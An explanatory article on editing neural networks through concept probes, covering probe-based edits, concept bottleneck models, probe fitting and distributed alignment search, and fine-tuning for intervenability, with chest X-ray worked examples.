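# Fine-tuning neural networks so that edits through concept probes change their predictions

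## What does it mean to edit a network through a concept probe?

Neural networks that classify medical images usually compute a diagnosis directly from pixels, through layers of unlabeled numbers. Suppose a doctor runs a chest X-ray through such a network and it returns "normal", although she can see fluid in the lung. She would do better to correct that one finding and have the network recompute the diagnosis than to override the output herself. The link between the findings and the diagnosis may be nonlinear and unknown to her, and overriding the output discards whatever the network has learned about that link.

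A *concept* is a human-understandable attribute of an input, usually present or absent, such as fluid in the lung, a bone spur, or a black wing on a bird. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict concepts from a network's internal activations. In a *concept edit*, a program changes those activations until the probe's predictions match the values the user wants, then runs the rest of the network on the edited activations. In an ordinarily trained network, the edit often barely changes the final prediction, and researchers have developed several training objectives meant to fix this.

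### The three-step procedure

Any feed-forward network can be cut at a layer and written as

prediction = g(h(x)),

where x is the input, h stands for all the layers up to the cut and g for all the layers after it. The vector z = h(x) is the *representation*, the list of activations at the cut. Writing the network this way changes nothing in its computation. It only fixes the place where the probe reads and the edit happens. In a *black-box model*, one trained on inputs and targets with no concept labels, no single entry of z has an assigned meaning, so there is no "fluid" number for the doctor to overwrite.

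*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) presents a simple way around this. Its test datasets include public collections of chest X-rays, with thirteen concepts such as edema, fracture and pneumonia. The target is whether the image shows any finding.

The first step is to train the probe q to predict the concept labels c from z while the network stays frozen. This takes a small set of inputs with concept labels, which for one of the X-ray collections was a tenth of the data, roughly 5,400 images. In the main experiments q is linear. For each concept, it takes a weighted sum of the entries of z and squashes the result into a probability.

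Second, edit the representation. The user supplies a list of concept values c′. In the simulated edits, concepts that nobody touches keep the value the probe already reported. Ideally one would find the vector z′ closest to z for which q(z′) equals c′ exactly. Laguna and colleagues solve a softer version, and look for the z′ that minimises

λ × concept loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′).

The concept loss is large when the probe's prediction from z′ differs from c′. The distance is Euclidean in most of the experiments. z′ starts at z, and gradient descent adjusts its entries while all the weights stay fixed.

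Third, feed z′ to g and read off the new prediction, g(z′).

Laguna and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a grizzly bear that a black-box model classifies as an otter. The probe outputs 0.08 for "fierce", 0.91 for "timid", 0.03 for "muscle" and 0.09 for "walks". The user sets these values to 1, 0, 1 and 1. After the edit, the probability of "otter" drops from 1.00 to 0.00 and that of "grizzly bear" rises from 0.00 to 1.00.

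### What λ trades off

The weight λ sets how much matching the user's values matters relative to staying near the original representation. For example, suppose the user wants to switch on the only concept in a linear probe, whose weight vector w has length ‖w‖. When the probe outputs probability p, the concept loss pulls z′ along w with strength λ(1 − p)‖w‖, while the distance term pulls it back with a constant strength of 1. The edit therefore moves z′ along w until the two pulls are equal, which happens when the probe outputs 1 − 1/(λ‖w‖). If the concept loss's pull is weaker than 1 at the start, z′ stays at the original representation.

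For example, suppose ‖w‖ = 5 and the probe initially reads 0.08. At λ = 0.2, the edit does nothing. At λ = 0.8, it stops when the probe reads 0.75, and at λ = 3.2, when it reads about 0.94. So a user who asks for "fluid: present" gets a reading below 1, and how far below depends on λ, which she probably never sees.

Raising λ can move edited representations away from those that real inputs produce. Laguna and colleagues plotted original and edited representations of synthetic data along the two directions in which the originals vary most. At λ = 0.2, the edited representations mostly stayed among the originals, but at λ = 0.4, many lay outside the region the originals occupied. Yet larger λ made edits more effective at improving predictions across the values they tried, from 0.2 to 3.2. For the main experiments, they used 0.8 as an average case, without tuning it. That is twice the value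 at which the synthetic representations had visibly shifted.

The formula in the second step contains the probe q but not g, so the search is for a representation that satisfies the probe, whether or not the later layers respond to the change. With a linear probe and Euclidean distance, the edit moves z only along the directions the probe weighs, and g may barely respond to those directions. This is the main way an edit can fail to change the prediction, and the later training objectives address it by changing g, h or both so that g responds to the edit. Fine-tuning for intervenability, for instance, trains the probe once, then repeats the second and third steps inside the training loop and penalises wrong predictions after the edit.

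### Networks with the concepts built in

An alternative is to build the concepts into the network from the start, so that no search is necessary. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer to have exactly one neuron per concept, trained those neurons to match concept labels, and passed only their values to the remaining layers. The user of such a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) edits a concept by overwriting its neuron's value, and the change always reaches the final layers because they have no other input. In a test on knee X-rays, the network graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, and supplying the true values of two concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

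Even in a concept bottleneck model, an edit that changes the prediction may not improve it. Koh and colleagues trained one model to grade knee X-rays with very little weight on matching the concept labels. Its bottleneck values matched their named concepts poorly, and replacing them with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

The larger drawback is that a CBM needs concept labels for the whole training set, which few real datasets have. The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. In a task with 200 bird species, the best of Koh and colleagues' CBMs misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, although on the knee X-rays the CBMs did as well as the standard network or slightly better. Koh and colleagues also considered probing a standard network, but objected that a combination of neurons that predicts a concept well does not show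 how to change that concept alone. The search for a nearby z′ only partly answers this objection, because it controls the probe's output but not the network's prediction.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) keep the early layers h of a trained network frozen, find one direction in z for each concept, and measure how far z extends along each. They then discard the original head g and train a simple one that receives only these concept scores. The concept labels can come from a different dataset, and 50 pairs of images per concept were enough to find the directions. How much accuracy a *post hoc CBM* loses depends on how well the concept list covers the task. With eight dermatological concepts, their skin-lesion classifier had an AUROC (explained below) of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100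 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%.

Adding a second path from z to the output, alongside the concept scores, brought the CIFAR-100 figure back up to 68.0%. But the information on that path bypasses the concepts, so editing a concept score doesn't change it.

Good accuracy in a post hoc CBM is also weak evidence that its concepts match their labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that a bottleneck of random directions can reach competitive accuracy. With enough random directions, the new head can in effect reconstruct z and classify from it.

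Editing a black box through a probe requires less than either kind of CBM. It keeps the original head and needs concept labels only for the small set used to train the probe. Unlike a CBM, however, it does not guarantee that the final layers will respond to the edit.

### Corrections and counterfactual edits

The doctor who adds the missing fluid is making a *correction*, which replaces a predicted concept value with the true one. A *counterfactual edit* sets a concept to a value the input does not have. For example, a radiologist looking at a knee with a bone spur might ask whether the network would still grade the arthritis as severe without the spur. Laguna and colleagues give another example, which they call "steering". They start from a correctly classified grizzly and edit its concepts until the network outputs "polar bear".

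Corrections and counterfactual edits have to be evaluated differently. A correction should move the prediction towards the input's own label. A counterfactual edit has no such label, because no dataset contains this same knee without its spur. Someone has to supply a rule for what the output should become, and a poor rule makes the test unreliable.

The effect of either kind of edit on the prediction doesn't show how treating the patient would affect the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the network's value for swelling can then make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not help the joint.

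Most published tests use corrections, and they simulate the doctor by copying true labels into c′. Laguna and colleagues usually pick the concepts at random and set them to their true values, whether or not the probe had predicted them correctly. In some runs they favour the concepts the probe is least certain about. An *intervention curve* plots performance on the target against the number of concepts corrected. The more steeply it climbs, the more the corrections help.

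### How performance is measured

The vertical axis of these curves often shows one of three scores. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a study of cancer imaging, replaced only the wrong concept predictions of a bottleneck model with true labels. This raised the AUROC for diagnosis by 0.011 for masses and by 0.139 for lung nodules. The test was idealised because it assumed that someone knows which predictions are wrong.

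AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that get flagged. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually raises recall and lowers precision, and AUPR averages precision over the whole range of recall. Random guessing scores about the proportion of positives, so AUPR is a much stricter measure than AUROC when positives are rare. On one of the X-ray collections, the probe on Laguna and colleagues' black-box model averaged an AUROC of 0.743 across the concepts but an AUPR of only 0.170. A doctor who saw only the AUROC would trust the probe's positive readings too much.

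The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the finding is present and 0.81 if it is absent. With several classes, the squared differences are summed across classes for each case. AUROC and AUPR depend only on how the network ranks the cases, so it can do well on both even if its probabilities are far too confident, which the Brier score penalises.

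### What a training method has to get right

*Edit reliability* is the extent to which a concept edit changes the prediction in the way it should. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) similarly calls a probe "intervention-faithful" to the extent that the output after an edit matches what the ground truth predicts for the new concept value. *Ordinary accuracy* is performance on inputs that nobody edits. It matters because a doctor will leave most images unedited, and better responses to her edits would not be worth more errors on the rest.

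*Probe faithfulness* is the extent to which a network bases its predictions on the same information the probe reads. High probe accuracy does not establish it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a probe may pick up something that is only correlated with the concept, and the later layers may never use the information it finds. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found final-layer activations from which a probe could read the count accurately, but swapping them for activations from another image did not affect the answer. It also found middle-layer activations that changed the answer when swapped, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

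## Why do such edits often fail to change the prediction?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can predict a concept equally well while picking out different directions in the representation. The network may use only some of those directions, or none.

An edit may leave the prediction unchanged because the later layers use the concept but read it along a direction that the edit barely touched. A better probe or edit can then solve the problem without changing the network. Or the later layers may not use the concept at all, in which case no probe will help and the network needs retraining. The two cases are hard to tell apart, partly because a network can hold several copies of a concept and use only one.

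### Probes that point along nearly constant directions

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen show how the usual way of fitting a probe can point it in the wrong direction. They study regression probes, which predict a number, such as a birth year, where a concept probe usually predicts presence or absence. The standard fit, ordinary least squares, picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Suppose we describe each representation by its coordinates along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates do not correlate with one another. The fit then splits into a separate problem for each direction, with the solution

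weight = covariance with the target / variance along the direction.

The probe's weight on a direction is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, divided by the variance of those activations. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, σ_f is that of the target, and n is the number of examples. Dividing by σ_v² gives a typical weight of σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. The probe can therefore put its largest weights on directions along which the activations hardly vary.

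Ridge regression adds a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights, and the solution becomes

weight = covariance / (variance + α/n).

The denominator now cannot fall below α/n, so the weight that chance gives to a nearly constant direction shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a probe is trained on 10,000 examples to predict a target with standard deviation 1. The network uses direction A, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so the probe gives A a weight of 0.25. The network doesn't use direction B, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. B's chance covariance with the target is about 0.0001, which gives it a weight of about 1. B hardly affects the probe's readings because it barely varies, but an edit moves the representation along each direction in proportion to its weight. The smallest edit that raises the reading by 1 moves the representation 0.24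 along A and 0.94 along B, which is 94 times B's standard deviation. With a ridge penalty of α = 100, B's weight falls to 0.01, and the smallest such edit moves the representation 4 along A and 0.16 along B.

Emneby and his co-authors tested this on Meta's open language model Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They took pairs of people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the network uses that direction to determine birth years, the predicted digit should move from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared gap between the prediction after the swap and the second person's decade. For comparison, they learned another direction by minimising this loss, using distributed alignment search (explained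 below).

The other test used a small transformer that predicts symbols generated by a process with three hidden states. To predict well, the transformer has to track the probability of each state, and the correct output can be calculated exactly for any set of these probabilities.

| Network | How they found the direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
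| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Intervention outcomes | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Small transformer | Intervention outcomes | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The least-squares probe decoded birth years best, but editing through it gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as making no edit. The ridge probe roughly halved the loss, to 7.1, but its control was still only partial, with a typical miss of 2.7 decades compared with 3.7 for no edit. In Llama, the ridge direction was 26° from the direction learned from intervention outcomes, while the least-squares direction was 85° from that learned direction. The agreement between the ridge and learned directions is informative because the ridge fit uses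 no interventions, although the choice of α did.

Ridge regression does not simply favour whatever varies most. The direction with the greatest variance in Llama varied about 6,700 times as much as the ridge direction, yet the ridge probe gave it little weight. Raising α too far also made the interventions worse again.

Testing the probe on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones. The same test would not have exposed it in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe decoded held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, but edits through it still did not change the prediction. Chance covariance cannot fully explain this failure, because the main fit on the small transformer used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single direction with almost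 no variance held 92% of the probe's squared weight, and the paper does not explain why that direction covaries with the target.

*Pretty Linear Liars* recommends trying a range of penalties and choosing the one whose edits work best, even if the probe is somewhat less accurate. The mathematics does not directly cover the yes/no probes that most concept edits use, but there is related evidence for these. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared ways of separating internal states in Llama-3.1-70B that precede code from those that precede reasoning. A linear probe separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while the difference between the two groups' average activations scored 0.945. On 200 maths problems, however, average tool use was 0.235 after adding the difference of averages, 1.235 after an equally long step along the probe's direction, and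 1.755 with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

This fits the ridge explanation. For a yes/no concept, the difference of averages points in the same direction as the covariance with the label, which is also the direction ridge regression approaches as its penalty becomes very large.

The type of probe can also matter. Laguna and colleagues edited a network without any fine-tuning and found that, on animal photographs, edits through a nonlinear probe improved its predictions more than edits through a linear one.

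### Readable concepts with little effect on the output

No method of building a direction works in every case. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model from Google, about invented places and people, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe could separate invented from real entities perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones. Adding the difference of averages, which had worked for tool use, made the model refuse less often. A direction built from the output weights of typical refusal words had more effect on refusals. This direction was nearly perpendicular (about 83°) to a similarly built direction for detecting invented entities.

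The results for output format were quite different in the same model. Gemma normally wraps JSON in code-block markers. One direction separated wrapped from unwrapped outputs, and adding it removed the wrapping in all the test queries.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling direction did not predict whether an edit would work. Measured in the same way, the angles were close to chance both for behaviours they could steer and for those they could not. They partly repaired the refusal edit without training by rotating the detecting direction 15° towards the refusal direction. The model then refused 73% and 60% of questions in two new categories of invented entities, and wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real entities. So a well-chosen edit may recover some of the desired behaviour even where the network makes little use of the information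 a probe can detect.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two models that handle both images and text. Probes were almost perfect in both models. Editing along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but editing along one or several directions had no selective effect in BAGEL.

### Several copies of the same concept

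An edit can also fail because the probe and the later layers use different copies of the concept. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, give the example of a representation that contains the same information twice. The probe needs only one copy and may learn to use the second, while the later layers use the first. Gradient descent through the probe then changes only the second copy, so the output stays the same. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the information.

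Researchers found signs of such redundancy in BERT, a language model from 2018. They split each word's 768 activations into halves and estimated how much information each half held about the word's position in the sentence's grammatical tree. The halves held 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the full set held 2.7. This is far less than the sum of the halves, which suggests that they held much of the same information.

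Tucker and colleagues addressed this with a *dropout probe*. They hid a random subset of the activations from the probe in each training batch, so it had to learn from every copy of the concept information. Edits through the probe then change all the copies. They made these edits by the same kind of gradient search as in the three-step procedure, but without the term that keeps z′ close to z.

One test used ambiguous text such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that grammatical edits had no effect on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. With dropout probes, the effects were much larger and more stable. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting grammar, so the larger effects were not due to more accurate probes. Editing towards the correct grammatical reading also improved the model's answers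 on 288 difficult questions, without retraining.

Dropout did not help in two other versions of BERT, which predict whether one sentence follows from another. No probe shifted their predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. These networks may not use grammar at all, or they may use it in a form that even dropout probes miss, and the experiment does not show which.

Later work suggests that redundancy can be extensive. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small networks that track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly fitted probe recovered almost all of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone.

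On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had removed less than 5% of the networks' accuracy, which would normally suggest that they did not use the information. Deleting the larger sets of directions removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 4%. In one run, the network did seem not to use the information at that layer, since it still solved the task after 23 deletions, when a new probe scored close to chance.

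Jiang deleted information, whereas a concept edit replaces it, but an edit along one direction can likewise leave the old value in many others. Later layers may also restore the old value. In the small language model Pythia-70M, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) removed a layer-four direction that marked memorised text. The probe's signal fell from 0.64 to 0.16 at that layer but partly recovered by layer six, and the model still reproduced the text.

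Changing more of the representation also causes problems, however. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that every leading method it tested had a tradeoff between completeness (how fully an edit changes the intended concept) and selectivity (how well it leaves everything else alone). Similarly, when Tucker and colleagues combined the highest dropout rates with the strongest edits, the benefit shrank. They suspect that the edited representations no longer resembled natural ones.

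Training can make a model store features less redundantly. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) trained a model to hold chosen features in 16 of its 3,072 dimensions. Afterwards, probes recovered those features less well from the other dimensions, although some information remained there.

### Learning where to edit in a frozen network

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which chooses directions because edits along them have the right effect, rather than because they predict the concept. DAS starts from a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules for computing each from the others. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, and rotates both representations with the same matrix. It then copies selected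 coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, until the output matches what the causal model gives after the same swap.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate why a layer may need to be rotated before an edit, using a network that computes "P and Q". Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20°, and the output is true if the sum of the two resulting activations minus 1.8 is positive. In the base input only Q is true, and in the source input both are true, so copying P from the source should make the output true. The base's activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and the source's first activation is 0.60. Copying that first activation into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still false. Rotating the layer back by 20° puts P and Q on separate coordinates.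 Copying the P coordinate and then restoring the 20° rotation gives 0.08, so the output is true.

DAS reached 100% *interchange accuracy* on two tasks, one about whether pairs of objects match and one about word meanings. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same output. Even a perfect score does not establish what the network represents. In the word task, what looked like a representation of "this word implies that one" turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words.

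To use DAS, the doctor with the X-ray would need a causal model that gives the right answer after every swap, and a second image to copy values from. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) removes both requirements for tasks with a short list of possible answers. The researcher supplies the list and a rule for how a swap should change the answer, and the method takes the expected answers from the frozen network's outputs. With equal data and training, it located variables about as well as DAS on the benchmark tasks where the paper compares them.

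A small controller can be trained to edit the representation towards a requested answer without a source input. In Gemma 2-2B, one such controller succeeded on 94.8% of new requests to change which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question, compared with 81.7% for the same kind of controller attached to a DAS subspace. For the carried digit in an addition, the first controller succeeded only 63.7% of the time, where chance is 50%.

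Because these methods optimise the output, they can find an edit that produces the desired answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a learned subspace can combine a direction that correlates with the concept but has no effect on the output with a dormant direction that real inputs hardly activate. Swapping values along the combination pushes the dormant direction to unusual values, which change the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that on CausalGym, a benchmark of language tasks, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score from copying the entire state at the same place. The learned edit thus had a much larger effect than the natural activations it was meant to transfer. CDAS, a recent variant, is designed to limit such overfitting by training the swap to match a distribution of outputs,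 rather than to maximise the probability of the desired answer as earlier objectives did.

Fine-tuning is unnecessary when the network already uses the concept and an edit of ordinary size can reach it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports such a case, in which steering along a probe's direction for whether a language model's answer is correct changed the model's outputs. DAS captured the causal effect in at most five dimensions, roughly in line with a method that picks directions by their covariance with the label.

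A direction can change the prediction even if the network doesn't use the concept. A network that doesn't use fluid in the lung to make its diagnosis still has directions that turn "normal" into "abnormal", and a search that rewards only the changed diagnosis may find one of them. The doctor would then think she was adding fluid when she was overriding the diagnosis. A learned direction should therefore also track the concept on new images, and the edit should keep activations within the range that real images produce.

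### When the prediction should stay the same

Sometimes an edit should not change the prediction. Laguna and colleagues point out that a network should not rely on concepts that do not predict its target. If a doctor corrects a pneumonia model's reading of whether the patient is wearing a necklace, the diagnosis should stay the same.

Corrections can also have little effect because the representation already captures the concepts almost perfectly, leaving almost nothing to correct. A flat intervention curve would then be weak evidence about whether the network uses those concepts. A counterfactual edit is more informative in this case because it changes a concept that the network already represents correctly.

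Before retraining, it makes sense to use the labelled data to check that the concept helps predict the target and that the probe makes enough mistakes for corrections to matter. If both are true but better probes and edits still fail, the network has probably learned to predict the target from other features. Laguna and colleagues suspect that this happened in their chest X-ray networks, which benefited from corrections only after fine-tuning.

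## How does fine-tuning for intervenability work?

When the later layers g make little use of a concept, g has to learn to use it, because better probes and edits will not help. Laguna and colleagues train g to do this by measuring the usefulness of concept edits as a single number and deriving a training loss from it. The method keeps the network's architecture and needs no labelled data beyond the small set already used to fit the probe.

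### Measuring how much edits help

*Intervenability* is the expected fall in prediction loss when a user edits concepts:

intervenability = E[ loss(g(z), y) − loss(g(z′), y) ].

Here y is the true target, z and z′ are the representations before and after the edit, and E is an average over inputs and over the lists of concept values c′ that a user might supply for each input.

For a classifier, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a patient's X-ray is abnormal, and the network gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.61 before the doctor's edit and 0.67 after it. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so this patient contributes 0.1 to the average. A patient whose prediction gets worse after the edit contributes a negative amount.

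Intervenability resembles a common measure of how much a model relies on an input feature, which is how much the loss rises when a researcher scrambles that feature. Intervenability instead measures how much the loss falls when the researcher edits the concept values, usually by supplying the true ones.

A network's measured intervenability also depends on the probe, λ and the distance used in the search. When Laguna and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, edits helped their untuned networks less. On animal photographs, corrections even lowered the AUROC slightly. Intervenability can therefore be compared between two networks only if both are edited with the same procedure.

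### Choosing which concepts to edit

In a clinic, the doctor chooses the values in c′, but in an experiment, a program draws them from a probability distribution π, called the *intervention strategy*. This distribution can depend on the input, the probe's readings, the true concept values, the network's prediction and the true target.

The simplest strategy picks the concepts to correct at random. An uncertainty-based strategy favours concepts whose readings are close to 0.5. Laguna and colleagues score each concept at roughly 1/|reading − 0.5| and draw concepts with probability proportional to score. For readings of 0.45, 0.90 and 0.08, the scores are 20, 2.5 and 2.4, so the first draw picks the first concept about 80% of the time.

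The idea comes from earlier work on concept bottleneck models. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared six strategies for choosing which concepts to correct and found large differences between them. On bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections when concepts were chosen at random, but 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first.

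On a dermatology dataset, the best practical strategy was to pick the concept whose correction would change the prediction most on average. The program sets each concept to 0 and then to 1, measures how much the prediction changes each time, and averages the two changes, weighted by each value's predicted probability. In a bottleneck model, this takes two extra runs of the final layers per concept. In a black-box model, each run would also need a search for z′, so the thirteen X-ray concepts would require 26 searches.

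Correcting the concepts with the largest errors first worked very well on all the datasets. However, it requires knowing the true values in advance, so it is useful only as a benchmark.

Laguna and colleagues found that uncertainty-based selection beat random selection on animal photographs but made no difference on their synthetic data, where all the concepts are by design about equally hard to predict and equally useful. High intervenability can therefore result from a good choice of concepts to edit as well as from a responsive network.

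### Why maximising intervenability alone is dangerous

Intervenability is differentiable, so gradient descent could maximise it directly. But it is a difference between two losses, so training can increase it by making the unedited predictions worse.

One network can have higher intervenability than another even if its predictions are worse both before and after the edit. For the patient whose loss fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the first network's intervenability is 0.1. If another network gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.30 before the edit and 0.61 after it, its loss falls from 1.2 to 0.5, so its intervenability for this patient is 0.7. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a network could keep raising its intervenability by making its unedited predictions more and more confidently wrong.

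Laguna and colleagues therefore combine intervenability with the ordinary prediction loss. If "plain loss" is the loss on the unedited representation and "edited loss" is the loss after the edit, the combined objective to minimise is

plain loss − β × intervenability
= plain loss − β × (plain loss − edited loss)
= (1 − β) × plain loss + β × edited loss.

The weight β is greater than 0 and at most 1, so neither loss has a negative weight, and a worse unedited prediction cannot improve the objective by itself. At β = 0.5, the two networks in the example score 0.45 and 0.85, and the one with better predictions has the better score. At β = 2, the plain loss would have a weight of −1, and training would again reward bad unedited predictions.

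### Why the experiments use β = 1

At β = 1, the plain loss disappears and the objective is the average of loss(g(z′), y). Laguna and colleagues use this version and train only g, the layers after the probe. The earlier layers h and the probe stay fixed, and so does z.

Keeping h fixed makes the optimisation much simpler. If training also changed h, every update would change the representations, and the probe would gradually stop fitting them. An exact solution would need three nested levels. The innermost would fit the probe to the current representations, the middle would use that probe to search for each z′, and the outermost would update h and g. With h fixed, one probe is enough for the whole run, and the representations remain usable for any other task that relies on them.

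These are good reasons to freeze h, but freezing h does not require dropping the plain loss. With h frozen, training with β = 0.5 still needs only one probe and adds just one pass through g for each image. Setting β = 1 also does not force h to stay fixed. The search keeps z′ close to z, so the edited loss also depends on h, and training could reduce it by changing h.

A related method, from Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, keeps both terms by training concept-based models on their ordinary loss plus a weighted loss measured after correcting every concept. The extra term made training only about 10% longer for one type of model. One experiment gives this term a weight of 5, which is equivalent to β = 5/6 if we consider only the two prediction losses. As the weight grows without limit, the method approaches a standard way of training bottleneck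 models in which the final layers receive only true concept values.

Freezing h also prevents the early layers from learning to represent the concepts better. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary bird classifier and overwrote them with true concept values during training. The neurons learned to predict the concepts when they weren't overwritten, with an average AUROC of 0.81, even though nothing in the loss rewarded this.

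The main drawback of β = 1 is that the objective has no term to preserve predictions on unedited images. These predictions are still partly protected because g starts from its original weights and many edits are small. If the probe already predicts a concept correctly and confidently, correcting it barely changes z, so g still trains on some nearly unedited representations. Accuracy on unedited images can still fall, as it noticeably did on bird photographs.

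### The training loop

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fit the probe on the small labelled set, then freeze it together with h.
2. Shuffle the same set and split it into batches of 64 images.
3. Compute z and the probe's readings for each image in a batch.
4. Pick half the concepts at random and set them to their true values in c′. Leave the other half at the probe's readings.
5. Search for z′ as before, with λ = 0.8. Stop when z′ barely changes or the search reaches a maximum number of steps.
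6. Run g on z′, compare the prediction with the true target y, and update the weights of g to reduce the loss.

The program repeats steps 3 to 6 for every batch, then reshuffles the labelled set and starts again. Laguna and colleagues make 150 passes through this set, or 20 for the much larger ImageNet collection, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They call it the validation set and never fine-tune on the original training data. The X-ray collection has about 5,400 labelled images, so fine-tuning takes 85 batches per pass and nearly 13,000 updates in total.

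Fine-tuning changes only the layers after the one the probe reads, which are a small part of the network. In the X-ray classifiers, a standard image network feeds four fully connected layers, and the probe reads the output of the second, so fine-tuning changes only the last two. Fine-tuning took between ten minutes and an hour across the datasets, while training an X-ray classifier from scratch took up to ten hours.

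The search doesn't involve g, so once h and the probe are frozen, z′ depends only on the image and c′. At β = 1, the procedure is therefore ordinary supervised training of g on pairs of edited representations and true targets. A program could compute the edited representations in advance, but searching again in every pass lets it draw a new random half of the concepts each time.

Each correction encodes the true concept label in the representation, along the directions the probe uses. If the concept helps predict the target, those directions become more informative than they were in the original representations. Training then makes g rely more on them, which makes edits effective.

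The same mechanism can harm unedited predictions. Without an edit, those directions contain only the network's own estimates, including its errors, and g may now rely on them more than their accuracy justifies. Leaving half the concepts uncorrected during training should limit the problem. But the probe was trained on the same labelled images, so its readings are probably more accurate on them than they will be on new patients. Training may therefore include too few of the errors that will occur in later use.

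### A worked example

Suppose the representation has only two entries and the probe is linear with weights w = (1, 0), so that its reading for "fluid" is simply the first entry. To get an exact formula for the edit, let both the concept loss and the distance be squared, although the experiments use other losses. The search then minimises

λ(w·z′ − c′)² + ‖z′ − z‖².

At the minimum, the gradient with respect to z′ is zero, which gives

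z′ = z + λ(c′ − w·z′)w.

The edit thus moves z along w, but the right-hand side still contains z′. Taking the dot product of both sides with w and rearranging gives

c′ − w·z′ = (c′ − w·z) / (1 + λ‖w‖²).

Substituting this into the previous equation gives the edit formula:

z′ = z + [λ(c′ − w·z) / (1 + λ‖w‖²)] w.

With λ = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1, the edit closes four-fifths of the gap between the probe's reading and the requested value.

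Patient A has fluid in the lung and an abnormal X-ray, but her representation is z = (0.2, 1), so the probe outputs only 0.2. The doctor sets fluid to 1. The gap is 0.8, so the first entry of z rises by 0.64, giving z′ = (0.84, 1).

Let g be a logistic function with weights (0.1, 1) and bias −1.5. The probability of "abnormal" is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 0.1z₁ + z₂ − 1.5. The edit raises the probe's reading from 0.2 to 0.84, but it raises s only from −0.48 to −0.416 and the probability from 0.38 to 0.40, so the network still predicts "normal".

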